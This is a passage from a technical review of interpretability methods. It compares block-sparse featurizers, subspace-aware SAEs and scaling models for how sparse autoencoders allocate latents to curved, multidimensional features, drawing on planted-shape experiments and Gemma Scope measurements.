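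Partial correlation may hold up better because the other latents of a shape indicate whether the shape is active. Once the method accounts for them, a single latent of one shape adds little information about a single latent of another. Ising couplings use the same principle and might resist correlation similarly, but they aren't among the methods scored here. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried a similar coupling analysis on SAEs for vision models, "without great success".

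A merged group could sometimes be split back into separate shapes by looking at positions. Suppose two circles always appear together, but the position on one is independent of the position on the other. Knowing which latent fires for the first circle then doesn't help predict which one fires for the second, and the separability test of Engels and colleagues would divide the group correctly. The test might not separate month from temperature, because their positions also depend on each other.

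## Choose a dictionary whose unit is a subspace

People group latents after training to recover a unit that the SAE lacked. A block-sparse featurizer builds that unit into the dictionary. It divides its directions into small groups, called blocks, and switches each block on or off as a whole. A block of two directions can hold a circle, and a block of three can hold a sphere. An active block indicates that its feature is present, and the coordinates inside the block give the feature's value. Statisticians have used the same principle since 2006 in the group lasso, a form of regression that keeps or drops variables in groups.

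### Why the penalty counts blocks

Fel and colleagues derive the penalty from a model of how activations arise. Each feature has its own b-dimensional subspace. A feature is present with probability π, in which case its coordinates are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R. Otherwise, its coordinates are all zero. This is called a spike-and-slab prior, where the spike is the probability concentrated at zero and the slab is the uniform distribution over the ball. The activation x is the sum of the features' contributions plus normal noise with variance σ².

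The most probable code for x follows from adding up logarithms. An absent feature contributes log(1 − π). A present one contributes log π − log V, where V is the volume of the ball, because the density inside the ball is 1/V everywhere. Switching a feature on therefore costs log[(1 − π)V/π], whatever its coordinates are. The noise adds a cost of ‖x − x̂‖²/2σ². Multiplying everything by σ² gives the quantity to minimise:

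½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log[(1 − π)V/π]

The derivation determines the form of the penalty better than its size, because λ depends on V, which depends on the coordinates' units. Replacing the flat slab with a normal distribution adds a penalty on each active block's squared length, and a density that falls exponentially with length gives the group lasso penalty, the sum of the blocks' lengths.

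None of these penalties depends on the direction of a point within its block, and the reason is geometric. If a point in a plane has coordinates (0.6, 0.8) and we rotate the axes until one passes through it, its coordinates become (1, 0). The point hasn't moved, but its L1 norm has dropped from 1.4 to 1 and its number of non-zero coordinates from two to one. A penalty on coordinates therefore favours some axes over others, although the feature has no preferred axes. The point's length is 1 in both cases, and length is the only property of a single point that no rotation can change.

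The same reasoning rules out ReLU inside a block, since two non-negative coordinates can't hold a centred circle.

### Three featurizers and one selection step

Finding the best set of blocks for every input is too slow in general (the problem is NP-hard), so a practical featurizer has to approximate. Fel and colleagues built three versions, all with a linear decoder and coordinates of either sign:

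- The Vanilla version has a free encoder and decoder, like an ordinary SAE. It keeps the k blocks with the greatest length and sets the others to zero.
- The Grassmannian version uses the same rule but forces the directions within each block to be perpendicular and of length one. Its encoder is the transpose of its decoder, multiplied by a single learned number. The name comes from the Grassmannian, the mathematical space whose points are subspaces.
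- The Group Lasso version has a free encoder too, but it shortens every block by a learned threshold and switches off those shorter than the threshold. Its training loss includes the sum of the blocks' lengths.

For example, suppose a dictionary has four blocks of two directions each, and the encoder produces the coordinates in the second column:

| Block | Coordinates | Length | Keep the 2 longest blocks | Group lasso, threshold 0.5 | Ordinary TopK, 4 latents |
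|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, −0.7) | 0.92 | (0.6, −0.7) | (0.27, −0.32) | (0.6, 0) |
| B | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.81 | (0, 0) | (0.30, 0.04) | (0.8, 0) |
| C | (−0.5, 0.7) | 0.86 | (−0.5, 0.7) | (−0.21, 0.29) | (0, 0.7) |
| D | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.22 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.2) |

The block rule keeps A and C with all their coordinates. It drops B, which has the largest single coordinate but ranks third in length. An ordinary TopK SAE with the same number of active coordinates picks the four largest positive ones, which come from four different blocks, so it loses half of A's coordinates and half of C's. The group lasso leaves three blocks active because it has no fixed limit on the number of blocks. If we rotated C's axes until its coordinates were (0.86, 0), the block rule would still keep A and C, but TopK would rank C's first coordinate above all the others.

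### Scores on the planted shapes

Fel and colleagues tested all three versions on their 128 planted features, with four active per sample. They matched each feature to the block whose firing best predicted its presence, decoded that block alone, and measured the share of the feature's variance that the block reconstructed. The versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 of a least-squares fit given the active subspaces. The TopK SAE reached only about 0.53, even though it could use as many latents per feature as the feature has embedding dimensions.

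The test also included two other methods whose units have several dimensions. SMixAE, which divides its dictionary among small "experts" with a few coordinates each, scored 0.71. Its encoder shrinks negative values before computing those coordinates, and it chooses the active experts across a whole batch of inputs. After Fel and colleagues removed the shrinking and chose experts separately for each input, the score rose to 0.85.

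The other method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), failed for a more basic reason. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses it to divide a language model's activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation. MFA assumes that each activation comes from one region, as x = μ + Wz + noise. If several regions could have generated an activation, its reconstruction is a weighted average of the reconstructions from those regions, with weights that add up to one.

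A weighted average can't reproduce a sum. If an activation is the sum of four equally long contributions at right angles, the best weighted average gives each a weight of ¼. This leaves ¾ of every contribution unexplained and recovers only 1 − (¾)² = 0.44 of the variance. MFA's overall reconstruction on the planted data levelled off near 0.47, and its score per feature was 0.38. But the subspaces it had learned were mostly sound. When Fel and colleagues selected several for each input and fitted their contributions jointly, the score rose to 0.88. They call this repair a heuristic because it abandons MFA's starting assumption.

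The planted data are sums of shapes, which block-sparse featurizers assume and MFA doesn't. The test shows which methods can separate such sums into their component shapes. The ranking could be different if the activations of a real network fall into separate regions instead.

### Features that still split

Two months later, Jerpelea and Ananthram published an independent test of the Grassmannian version, using 256 blocks of three directions each, with four of the blocks active at a time. Its mean score was 0.77, whether or not the features were correlated. Single SAE latents averaged 0.36, though the scoring may have put them at a disadvantage.

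A score of 0.77 is still well below the 0.93 to 0.97 of the original study. To find out what caused the losses, Jerpelea and Ananthram trained the featurizer ten times from different random starts. A single block almost always recovered the segments, spheres, helices and tori. It recovered the other shapes, which include circles, disks and Swiss rolls, in some runs but not in others. Each feature needed one block, two blocks or more than eight to reach an R² of 0.8, and they counted more than eight as a failure. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one of the ten runs.

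Features split across blocks even when there were exactly 128 blocks for 128 features, so splitting doesn't require surplus blocks. With equal numbers, a feature can take two blocks only if others share a block or have none. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight features in a single block. There is room for such sharing because 128 blocks of three directions provide 384 dimensions, and the features need only 237.

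The two blocks divide a Swiss roll's axes between them, whereas an SAE tiles a shape by region. Each block holds some of the roll's dimensions, and adding the two contributions restores the shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. In each pair, both blocks began to specialise in the same feature at around the third pass through the data. Their subspaces grew more alike for a while, then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular.

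Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand the process, but they tentatively suggest that both blocks first learn the feature's strongest direction of variation. Each is then trained on the samples where it fires, which reinforces the differences between them. Once the blocks are perpendicular, each covers variation that the other misses, so removing either would raise the loss. They would reconstruct the feature best by firing together, but there are only four active blocks for four active features, so a second block for one feature takes the place of a block for another. The pairs therefore fire together only a little more often than they would by chance.

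### Tournament Top-K

Jerpelea and Ananthram propose a different selection rule to stop two blocks from sharing a feature. For each sample, it works as follows:

1. Rank the blocks by length and accept the longest.
2. Take the next block and measure its overlap with each block accepted so far, counting only the directions that the blocks actually use.
3. If the overlap with an accepted block exceeds 0.1, skip the new block and record a win for the accepted one. Otherwise accept the new block.
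4. Stop when k blocks have been accepted.

If the overlap of two blocks exceeds 0.5, the block that has won more often beats the other from then on. This rule starts only after about 16 passes through the data, so that the blocks have time to specialise.

The method uses two thresholds because, early on, blocks that will split a feature look much like blocks that overlap for a while and then settle on different features. The lower threshold identifies true splits only about a third of the time, so its decisions are temporary. Two blocks that share a feature then have to take turns representing it. Each must reconstruct the whole feature when it is selected, which makes their subspaces more alike and pushes the overlap past 0.5. Blocks with different features don't have to reconstruct the same thing, so their subspaces drift apart.

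On the correlated data, the rule raised the fraction of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. (The 0.77 matches the mean R² above only by coincidence.) The thresholds suit planted data, where we know which pairs are true splits. Features in a real network may overlap more, in which case the rule would stop two distinct features from being active together.

### Blocks of different sizes

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing block sizes to match the planted features, which span one, two or three dimensions. They tried four selection rules with this mixture, and all four failed.

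Ranking blocks by length favors the three-dimensional ones, because a block with more directions captures more of any input. Most of the segments ended up in three-dimensional blocks, and recovery of curved features fell sharply. Dividing each block's length by the square root of its dimension produced the opposite bias. A segment of length 1 then scores 1 in its one-dimensional block, while a point on a sphere of radius 1 scores 0.58 in its three-dimensional block. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the block's dimension also failed, as did replacing the ranking with a JumpReLU threshold.

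Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that blocks of mixed sizes would have a lower loss than blocks of equal size if features were assigned to them correctly, so the obstacle is training. A feature settles in a block during the first few passes, and moving it to another would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it.

### Why the scores differ

Chang and Krutsylo rebuilt the planted test for their own work and ran all three versions, which makes the two earlier studies easier to compare.

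| | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram | Chang and Krutsylo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions per block | best of several (4 for Vanilla) | 3 | 4 |
| Blocks | best of several (256 for Vanilla) | 256 | 256 |
| Active blocks | best of several (4 for Vanilla) | 4 | 4 (3.8 on average for Group Lasso) |
| Vanilla | 0.93–0.97 for all three versions | not tested | 0.968 |
| Grassmannian | 0.93–0.97 for all three versions | 0.77 | 0.868 |
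| Group Lasso | 0.93–0.97 for all three versions | not tested | 0.933 |

The choice of version explains part of the gap. Jerpelea and Ananthram studied only the Grassmannian version, which was clearly the weakest of the three in Chang and Krutsylo's runs.

Its tied encoder is probably one reason. A Grassmannian block projects the whole input onto its subspace, so it takes in all the interference from the other three active features. The squared length of this interference averages 9/128 for three directions and 12/128 for four, compared with 1 for the feature itself. A block that contained exactly the right subspace would score about 0.93 or 0.91, or slightly more if its spare directions pointed where the other features are weak. A free encoder can give less weight to the directions with the most interference. The best single encoding matrix for features like these would score about 0.98,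 by a rough random-matrix estimate.

That estimate fits another of Chang and Krutsylo's results. They trained a supervised variant of the Vanilla version, with the same architecture, by giving it each feature's true contribution. This variant scored 0.982, and the unsupervised Vanilla version scored only about 0.01 lower, so it can't have lost much to splitting. Jerpelea and Ananthram's blocks scored 0.16 below what perfect blocks of their type would reach, probably mostly because of splitting.

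The calculation doesn't explain why the Grassmannian scored 0.87 with four directions and 0.77 with three, since the fourth direction adds interference. Chang and Krutsylo kept the better of two learning rates for each run, and Fel and colleagues reported the best setting from a sweep, so tuning may have affected the scores. Jerpelea and Ananthram also leave out the learned multiplier on the encoder, but if the subspaces are correct, including it would change the score by less than 0.01. Training the Grassmannian with three and four directions at the same learning rates would show whether the extra direction prevents splits.

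### Subspace-aware SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi arrived at a similar design by asking how many decoder directions an ordinary SAE needs for one feature. Their lower bound, already stated for TopK SAEs, comes from a counting argument. Suppose a feature fills a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, and only k latents may fire for it, with k less than d. Any k directions span a flat piece of the subspace, and the points within ε of that piece make up a share of the sphere roughly proportional to (ε/t)^(d−k). N directions give at most N^k such pieces. To cover the whole sphere, N^k must be at least on the order of (t/ε)^(d−k), so N grows at least as fast as (t/ε)^((d−k)/k).

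For a feature with eight dimensions, halving the error multiplies this bound by 8 if two latents may fire and by 2 if four may fire. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to inputs with several active features, but it is much weaker there because interference adds the coherence times the number of active features times t to ε. With a coherence of 0.1 and four active features, this adds 0.4t, so the bound stops growing long before the error is small.

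Their subspace-aware SAE, or SASA, keeps the s longest blocks, as the Vanilla version does. Its loss also includes the nuclear norm of each block's combined encoder and decoder matrix, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. This penalty shrinks the dimensions that a block hardly uses. For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that if the penalty is not too strong, the loss is lowest when one block handles the whole sphere. If several blocks each handled a region of the sphere, the penalty would count the same dimensions more than once.

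The penalty gives no such protection against the splits that Jerpelea and Ananthram saw. A projection onto three perpendicular directions has a nuclear norm of 3. A projection onto two of those directions and a projection onto the third have nuclear norms of 2 and 1, which also add up to 3, so dividing a feature's axes between two blocks doesn't increase the penalty. The split harms the reconstruction only when the two blocks can't fire together. The proof covers one feature with one active block, so the two blocks never fire together in that case.

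Dalili and Mahdavi tested SASA on the same planted data as the TopK SAE whose latents spread out when only 32 could fire. They allowed four active blocks, the same as the number of active features, and turned off the nuclear-norm penalty. In the table, "blocks needed" is the number of blocks whose directions together span 90% of a feature's subspace.

| | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
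|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks needed, 16 directions per block | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Blocks needed, 8 directions per block | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Variance explained, 16 directions per block | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| Variance explained, 8 directions per block | 91.6% | 96.0% | 97.6% | 84.1% | 83.0% |

These numbers are close to the minimum possible. But the count measures how many blocks span a feature, not how many fire for it, so it wouldn't reveal a redundant block. With eight directions per block, the large features need two of the four active blocks. That probably explains why even the one-dimensional features lost accuracy, since they share those four blocks with the large features.

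In a separate test with ten directions per block, the penalty lowered the number of dimensions that a block used for a one-dimensional feature from 7.1 to 4.2. Blocks for eight-dimensional features stayed at about 8. The penalty thus makes blocks use fewer dimensions for lower-dimensional features without requiring different block sizes, but 4.2 is a poor estimate of a true dimension of 1.

Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that learning subspaces takes less training data. If an SAE covers a feature with N directions and one latent fires at a time, it needs more than roughly N log N samples to use every direction at least once. N grows as (t/ε)^(d−1), where d is the subspace's dimension, while their bound for estimating the subspace grows as (t/ε)². On these bounds, subspaces have a clear advantage only when d is at least four, which excludes circles and spheres. But their subspace bound is loose,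 since without noise any d points in general position span the subspace.

On GPT-2, SASA reconstructed less accurately than ordinary SAEs, preserving 98.7% of the model's predictive performance compared with 99.6% for TopK. But its blocks held more information about a feature's value. A classifier given one block of six directions identified which member of a family (such as weekdays, months or countries) was present with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for a classifier given up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE.

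### Short arcs instead of whole subspaces

Researchers in signal processing faced a related problem more than a decade earlier. A recording may be the sum of a few copies of a known waveform, each shifted in time by an unknown amount. The possible shifted copies form a continuous curve, and the usual dictionary contains copies at regularly spaced shifts. If the spacing is wide, most true shifts fall between two entries, but narrowing it makes neighbouring entries nearly identical and sparse recovery unreliable.

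Ekanadham, Tranchina and Simoncelli (2011), in *Recovery of Sparse Translation-Invariant Signals With Continuous Basis Pursuit*, give each dictionary entry additional functions that interpolate between neighbouring shifts. Shifting a waveform doesn't change its norm, so its shifted copies form a curve on a sphere, and a short piece of that curve is nearly a circular arc. *Spectral Compressive Sensing with Polar Interpolation* (2013) explains that three dictionary elements are enough to reconstruct any point on such an arc. The largest interpolation coefficients show which arc is active, and their proportions show the position on it. Ekanadham and colleagues report much sparser solutions than the usual method at the same accuracy, with a smaller dictionary.

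Each entry acts as a block covering a short stretch of the curve, so the dictionary still tiles the curve, but with far fewer tiles. The error from approximating a smooth curve by a circle through three of its points shrinks with the cube of the spacing, whereas the error from using the nearest single entry shrinks only in proportion to the spacing.

The approach suits curves that wind through many dimensions, which Michaud and colleagues left as an open case for SAEs. A single block would need as many directions as the curve's embedding dimension to hold the whole curve, while a chain of arcs needs only three per arc. But continuous basis pursuit starts from a known waveform and a known kind of change, and in a neural network both would have to be learned.

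### Setting the block size, number of blocks and sparsity

Reconstruction error isn't a sound basis for these choices. When Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on DINOv3, a large image model, reconstruction improved whenever blocks became larger, more numerous or more often active.

They compared description lengths instead, meaning the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. This includes the bits needed to list the active units, and blocks make that list much shorter. Naming 48 active latents out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits. Naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192, with three directions each, takes about 164 bits for the same number of coordinates. Larger blocks leave less error to transmit but require more coordinates, so the total has a minimum. The minimum lay between two and four directions per block for the Grassmannian version, and between one and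 three for the Vanilla version. Fel and colleagues warn that these minima are shallow.

One can also make the blocks larger than necessary and measure how much of each is used. Fel and colleagues used the stable rank, which is a block's total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction. The stable rank averaged between two and four, even in blocks with 16 directions. It can understate the embedding dimension. For example, a steep planted helix with 91% of its variance along its axis spans three dimensions but has a stable rank of 1.1.

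| Setting | Signs that it is too low | Signs that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Directions per block | A feature needs two or more blocks, each with some of its axes | One block holds several unrelated features |
| Number of blocks | Features share a block or go missing | Several small blocks cover a feature that one could hold |
| Active blocks per input | The weaker of the active features drop out | Features split across blocks |

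Jerpelea and Ananthram found that splits and shared blocks can occur even when all three settings match the data, so one has to inspect the blocks as well. If a block holds several straight features that are rarely active together, its points lie along separate lines through zero, and the mixture test of Engels and colleagues should detect them. Two independent features that are often active together should fail the separability test.

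A split is harder to see, because each half can look like a complete feature of lower dimension. Retraining the featurizer from another random start helps reveal splits. Jerpelea and Ananthram compared the blocks of two runs by when they fired, and found that most blocks had one clear partner in the other run. The match was weaker for blocks whose features tended to split, so a block without a clear partner is a good place to look for a missing half.

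## Estimate how many features a dictionary has found

The number of features a dictionary represents differs from the number of latents, which the experimenter chooses before training. A circle uses four latents if half-axes capture it and perhaps 24 if the SAE tiles it. One latent may also represent parts of two shapes, and some latents never fire.

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes doesn't show how many features they have found. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents by matching each latent in the larger SAE to the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. Of the larger SAE's latents, 657 had no close match. The other 879 did, but the smaller SAE has only 768 latents, so some of them must share a match. Doubling the dictionary therefore added some new directions and some variations on old ones.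 Even a new direction may not be a new feature, because an extra tile on a coarsely tiled shape can lie far from all the existing tiles.

For discrete features, the estimated number of features can level off as the dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three small tasks, which limits how many meaningful features it can have. The SAEs had between half and 16 times as many latents as the network had neurons. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, the estimate levelled off. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing at every size tested, and with a penalty of 10 the features disappeared. The estimate may not level off for curved shapes, since the loss on high-dimensional spheres of fixed radius was still falling at 10,000 latents.

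### Dividing latents between features

Michaud and colleagues asked how many latents each feature would receive if training divided them in the best possible way. They adapted a model from Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, which describes how a neural network of limited capacity would divide that capacity among subtasks of different frequency. In the SAE version, the N latents are the capacity and the features are the subtasks. The model makes three assumptions:

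- each latent fires only when one particular feature is active;
- the latent's decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace;
- the subspaces of different features are perpendicular.

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared error on an input is then the sum of the errors on its active features. The sparsity penalty also splits into one part per feature, whether it adds up the activations or counts the active latents. If feature i is active on a share pᵢ of inputs and has nᵢ latents, the expected loss is

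p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N

Here Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the lowest average loss that nᵢ latents can achieve on feature i when it is active.

Real SAEs break these assumptions to some extent. Features in superposition don't have perpendicular subspaces, and SAEs sometimes share a latent between features. The model also fits TopK SAEs less well than SAEs with a penalty, because TopK fixes the total number of active latents. Latents used for one feature are then unavailable for other features present on the same input, so the loss no longer splits into independent parts.

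To get a prediction, Michaud and colleagues assume two power laws. With features sorted from most to least common, the frequency pᵢ falls as i^(−(1+α)). The loss on each feature falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents it receives. A large α means that frequencies drop quickly down the list, and a small β means that extra latents reduce a feature's loss slowly.

One more latent for feature i lowers the total loss by about

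β pᵢ nᵢ^(−(1+β))

If this gain were larger for one feature than for another, moving a latent between them would lower the loss. At the best division, the gain is therefore equal for all features that have latents, so nᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)), which falls as i^(−γ), where

γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

Let D be the number of features found. The rarest of them has about one latent, so nᵢ = (D/i)^γ, and adding up the latents gives

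N = D^γ × (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + D^(−γ))

What happens as N grows depends on whether γ is above or below 1.

If α < β, then γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets keeps growing, roughly as D^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The powers of D combine to give N ≈ D/(1−γ), or

D ≈ N(β−α)/(1+β)

The number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, and the total loss falls as N^(−α).

If β < α, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant, so D grows only as

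N^((1+β)/(1+α))

In the regime that Michaud and colleagues call pathological, most new latents go to features that the SAE has already found, and the loss falls as N^(−β).

Even when the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, a dictionary can use several latents per feature. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, for example, the formula approaches one feature for every eight latents as the dictionary grows. Brill also worked out the borderline case, in which α and β are equal and N is approximately D ln D. A dictionary with a million latents would then find about 88,000 features.

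### What one common shape can absorb

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent (1+β)/(1+α) is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7. A dictionary with ten times as many latents therefore finds about five times as many features (10^0.7 ≈ 5). The sum in brackets is about 2.9, so the most common feature receives about a third of all latents.

This calculation treats every feature as a shape that can use any number of latents, but even one such shape can make a dictionary find far fewer features than it has latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents with one common manifold among the features, and it found only 3 million features. The allocation rule gives almost the same number if α is 0.5, β is 0.05, every other feature needs exactly one latent, and the manifold is as common as the most common of those other features. The table applies these settings to dictionaries of different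 sizes.

| Latents | Features found if all are manifolds | Features found if only one is a manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 310 (3%) | 3,500 (35%) |
| 1,000,000 | 7,500 (0.8%) | 110,000 (11%) |
| 100,000,000 | 190,000 (0.2%) | 2,900,000 (3%) |

In the last row, the single manifold has about 97 million latents. Adding another would lower the manifold's loss by only about two ten-billionths, but the manifold occurs so often that this would reduce the overall loss as much as finding the next rare feature.

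The example's β of 0.05 comes from spheres of fixed radius and at most 10,000 latents, and the table assumes that the same power law continues to 97 million latents. The loss can't keep falling this way forever, because it includes an L1 penalty with a minimum above zero. For a sphere in eight dimensions, the ideal penalty for a basis of 16 latents is 2.33 times this minimum. At β = 0.05, the loss falls by that factor after a little more than seven tenfold increases in the number of latents, so the curve would have to flatten before a few hundred million latents. If the radius varied and the loss stopped falling at two latents per dimension, the shape would use only 16 latents and leave the rest for other features.

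To check the prediction at a small scale, one could plant an eight-dimensional sphere among many thousands of straight features whose frequencies fall as i^(−1.5), train SAEs of several sizes, and count how many straight features each finds. If the model is right, replacing the sphere with a thick shell should greatly raise the count. The test would also need a version with neither shape, because SAEs can miss many rare features even when every planted feature is straight.

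### How fast frequencies fall

Whether real SAEs are in the pathological regime depends on α and β, which nobody can measure directly in a language model. Michaud and colleagues estimated α from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They sorted the latents of two SAEs by how often they fire and plotted frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. The slope between the 100th and the 10,000th latent was −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They write that this would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents and features matched one to one.

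That doesn't follow from their formula. If pᵢ falls as i^(−(1+α)), the slope of the sorted frequencies is −(1+α), so the two slopes give α = −0.26 and α = −0.43. This correction reverses the conclusion, because an α of 0.5 is well above β = 0.05, while a negative α is below any positive β. This convention is easy to mix up with the one Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, for example, use for the default frequencies in their synthetic data. They write the frequencies as i^(−α), so their α is larger by one for the same slope.

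In an independent measurement, Peter and Søgaard (2025, *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*) trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on an early layer of Gemma-2-2b and counted firings on 100,000 new tokens. The sorted curve of firing counts had slopes between −1.00 and −1.20 in its middle and fell more steeply among the rarest latents.

Michaud and colleagues also mention a way to estimate α that they call highly speculative. If language models improve with size because they gradually learn these same features, then α should equal the exponent in the models' scaling laws. Published values for that exponent include 0.07 and 0.34.

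| Evidence | Slope of sorted frequencies | Implied α | Compared with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | −0.74 | −0.26 | below |
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents | −0.57 | −0.43 | below |
| Peter and Søgaard's TopK SAEs | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0 to 0.20 | either side |
| Scaling laws of language models | – | 0.07 to 0.34 | above |

The negative values of α can't describe the whole list of features if the list is very long. When α is zero or less, the sum of the frequencies grows without limit as the list gets longer, but only a limited number of features are active on a token, so the true curve must steepen somewhere beyond the measured range. This matters because the regime depends on the rare features still to be found, not on the common ones already in the dictionary.

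The frequencies of latents can also differ greatly from the frequencies of features. Suppose an SAE with 16,384 latents has one shattered manifold, with the same settings as in the table above. About 11,300 latents go to the manifold, and each fires on its own small patch, so they all have the same low frequency. In the sorted list they form a flat stretch from about rank 500 to rank 11,800. The average slope between ranks 100 and 10,000 is −0.53, although the true frequencies fall with a slope of −1.5. A slope close to the Gemma Scope values could therefore come from a dictionary in the pathological regime.

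Such a dictionary's curve would have a sharp bend and a long plateau, so its shape is more informative than its average slope. Peter and Søgaard report no plateau and an approximate power law in the middle of their curve, with an R² of about 0.87 to 0.89. That is evidence against one huge shattered shape, but it doesn't exclude many smaller ones, whose plateaus would lie at different heights and could blend into a smooth slope. It also doesn't exclude dilution, because each latent then fires on a much larger part of its shape. Bhalla and colleagues place current language model SAEs in the dilution regime.

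In both sets of SAEs, the larger dictionaries also have shallower curves. If each latent matched one feature, a larger dictionary would add rarer features to the end of the list and leave the slope between fixed ranks unchanged. The SAEs may differ in other ways, such as how many latents are active per token, but the shallower slopes are another reason not to treat sorted latents as a list of features.

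### Looking for latents that are too close together

If many latents tile one shape, neighbouring latents should have very similar decoder directions. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Gemma Scope SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b by computing the cosine between each latent's decoder direction and that of its nearest neighbour. The cosines were well above what random directions would give, but few were extremely high.

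Some of the SAEs had a group of 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined this group in an SAE with 262,000 latents and found that every such latent had a dead neighbour, one that didn't fire once in more than 250 million tokens. Because only one latent in each pair fires, the two aren't dividing a shape between them. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues have no explanation for the pairs, but they wonder whether the SAE began to tile a shape during training and then lost one latent from each pair because of the sparsity penalty.

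They got a different result when they trained a ReLU SAE with 7,680 latents on the image classifier InceptionV1. A meaningful fraction of the latents had near-identical neighbours. These could be tiles, but they could also be plain duplicates, which an L1 penalty hardly discourages. Two identical latents that each supply half of an activation produce the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty as one latent.

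The test is much better at detecting tiled circles than tiled high-dimensional shapes. On a circle, 26 evenly spaced latents are enough to bring every neighbouring pair above a cosine of 0.97. On a sphere in eight dimensions, it takes about 90,000 randomly placed latents for half of them to have a neighbour that close, and more if they are evenly spaced. With 10,000 random latents on that sphere, a typical latent has a cosine of about 0.94 with its nearest neighbour. The Gemma Scope result is therefore evidence against finely tiled circles, but only weak evidence against tiled spheres in six to eight dimensions, the shapes for which Michaud and colleagues measured the worrying β of 0.05.

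A high cosine is also ambiguous, because latents with similar directions can fire on different inputs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can point in exactly the same direction and never fire together, or point at right angles and always fire together, even when reconstruction is perfect. In practice, cosine and co-firing often agree. For two GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports an R² of 0.87 between the two measures among pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Checking when the near-identical InceptionV1 latents fire would still help distinguish exact duplicates, which fire on the same inputs, from shattered tiles, which don't.

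Suvorikova and colleagues propose a way to compare whole dictionaries that allows for splitting. They weight each latent by its average squared activation, then redistribute this weight from the latents of one SAE to those of another so that, overall, it moves between latents that fire as similarly as possible. If one latent in the first SAE corresponds to four narrower ones in the second, its weight is divided among the four. This shows where a larger dictionary has split a latent from a smaller one, but not whether the pieces belong to a continuous shape or are four separate features that the smaller dictionary had merged.

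Michaud and colleagues leave open which regime real SAEs are in, although the early plateau on shapes with varying radius is evidence against the pathological one.

### Scaling across 844 SAEs

In a larger study, *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured the reconstruction error of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they estimated how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, with 50 latents active per token. They compared this rate with geometric properties of the layer's activations, mainly intrinsic dimension and curvature.

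The error fell more slowly in layers with higher dimension and curvature. Curvature alone explained 98% of the variation between layers in the smaller model and 93% in the larger one. Depth could also explain this variation, since geometry changes gradually from layer to layer. To test this, Zaher and colleagues predicted the rates for blocks of consecutive layers left out of the fit. Dimension and curvature together predicted them well, with an R² of 0.83 and 0.96 in the two models, while formulas based on depth alone did poorly.

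Because dimension and curvature rise and fall together in real layers, Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial shapes that varied the two independently. Each shape began as a flat sheet with between 4 and 16 dimensions, which they bent by an adjustable amount into the rest of a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active at a time. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 sheets left flat almost perfectly. Among bent sheets with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the number of latents grew, and the amount of bending explained 9%. Bending mattered more for the error that remained at 4,096 latents, where it explained 51% of the variation and dimension explained 23%.

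Michaud and colleagues didn't test bent sheets like these, which ripple through many dimensions. Although points on the sheets lie at varying distances from the centre, extra latents kept reducing the error, so the early plateau on thick shells may not extend to shapes that ripple. But because each shape had its own SAE, the experiment shows only that such a shape can use many latents. It doesn't show that the shape would leave fewer for rarer features.

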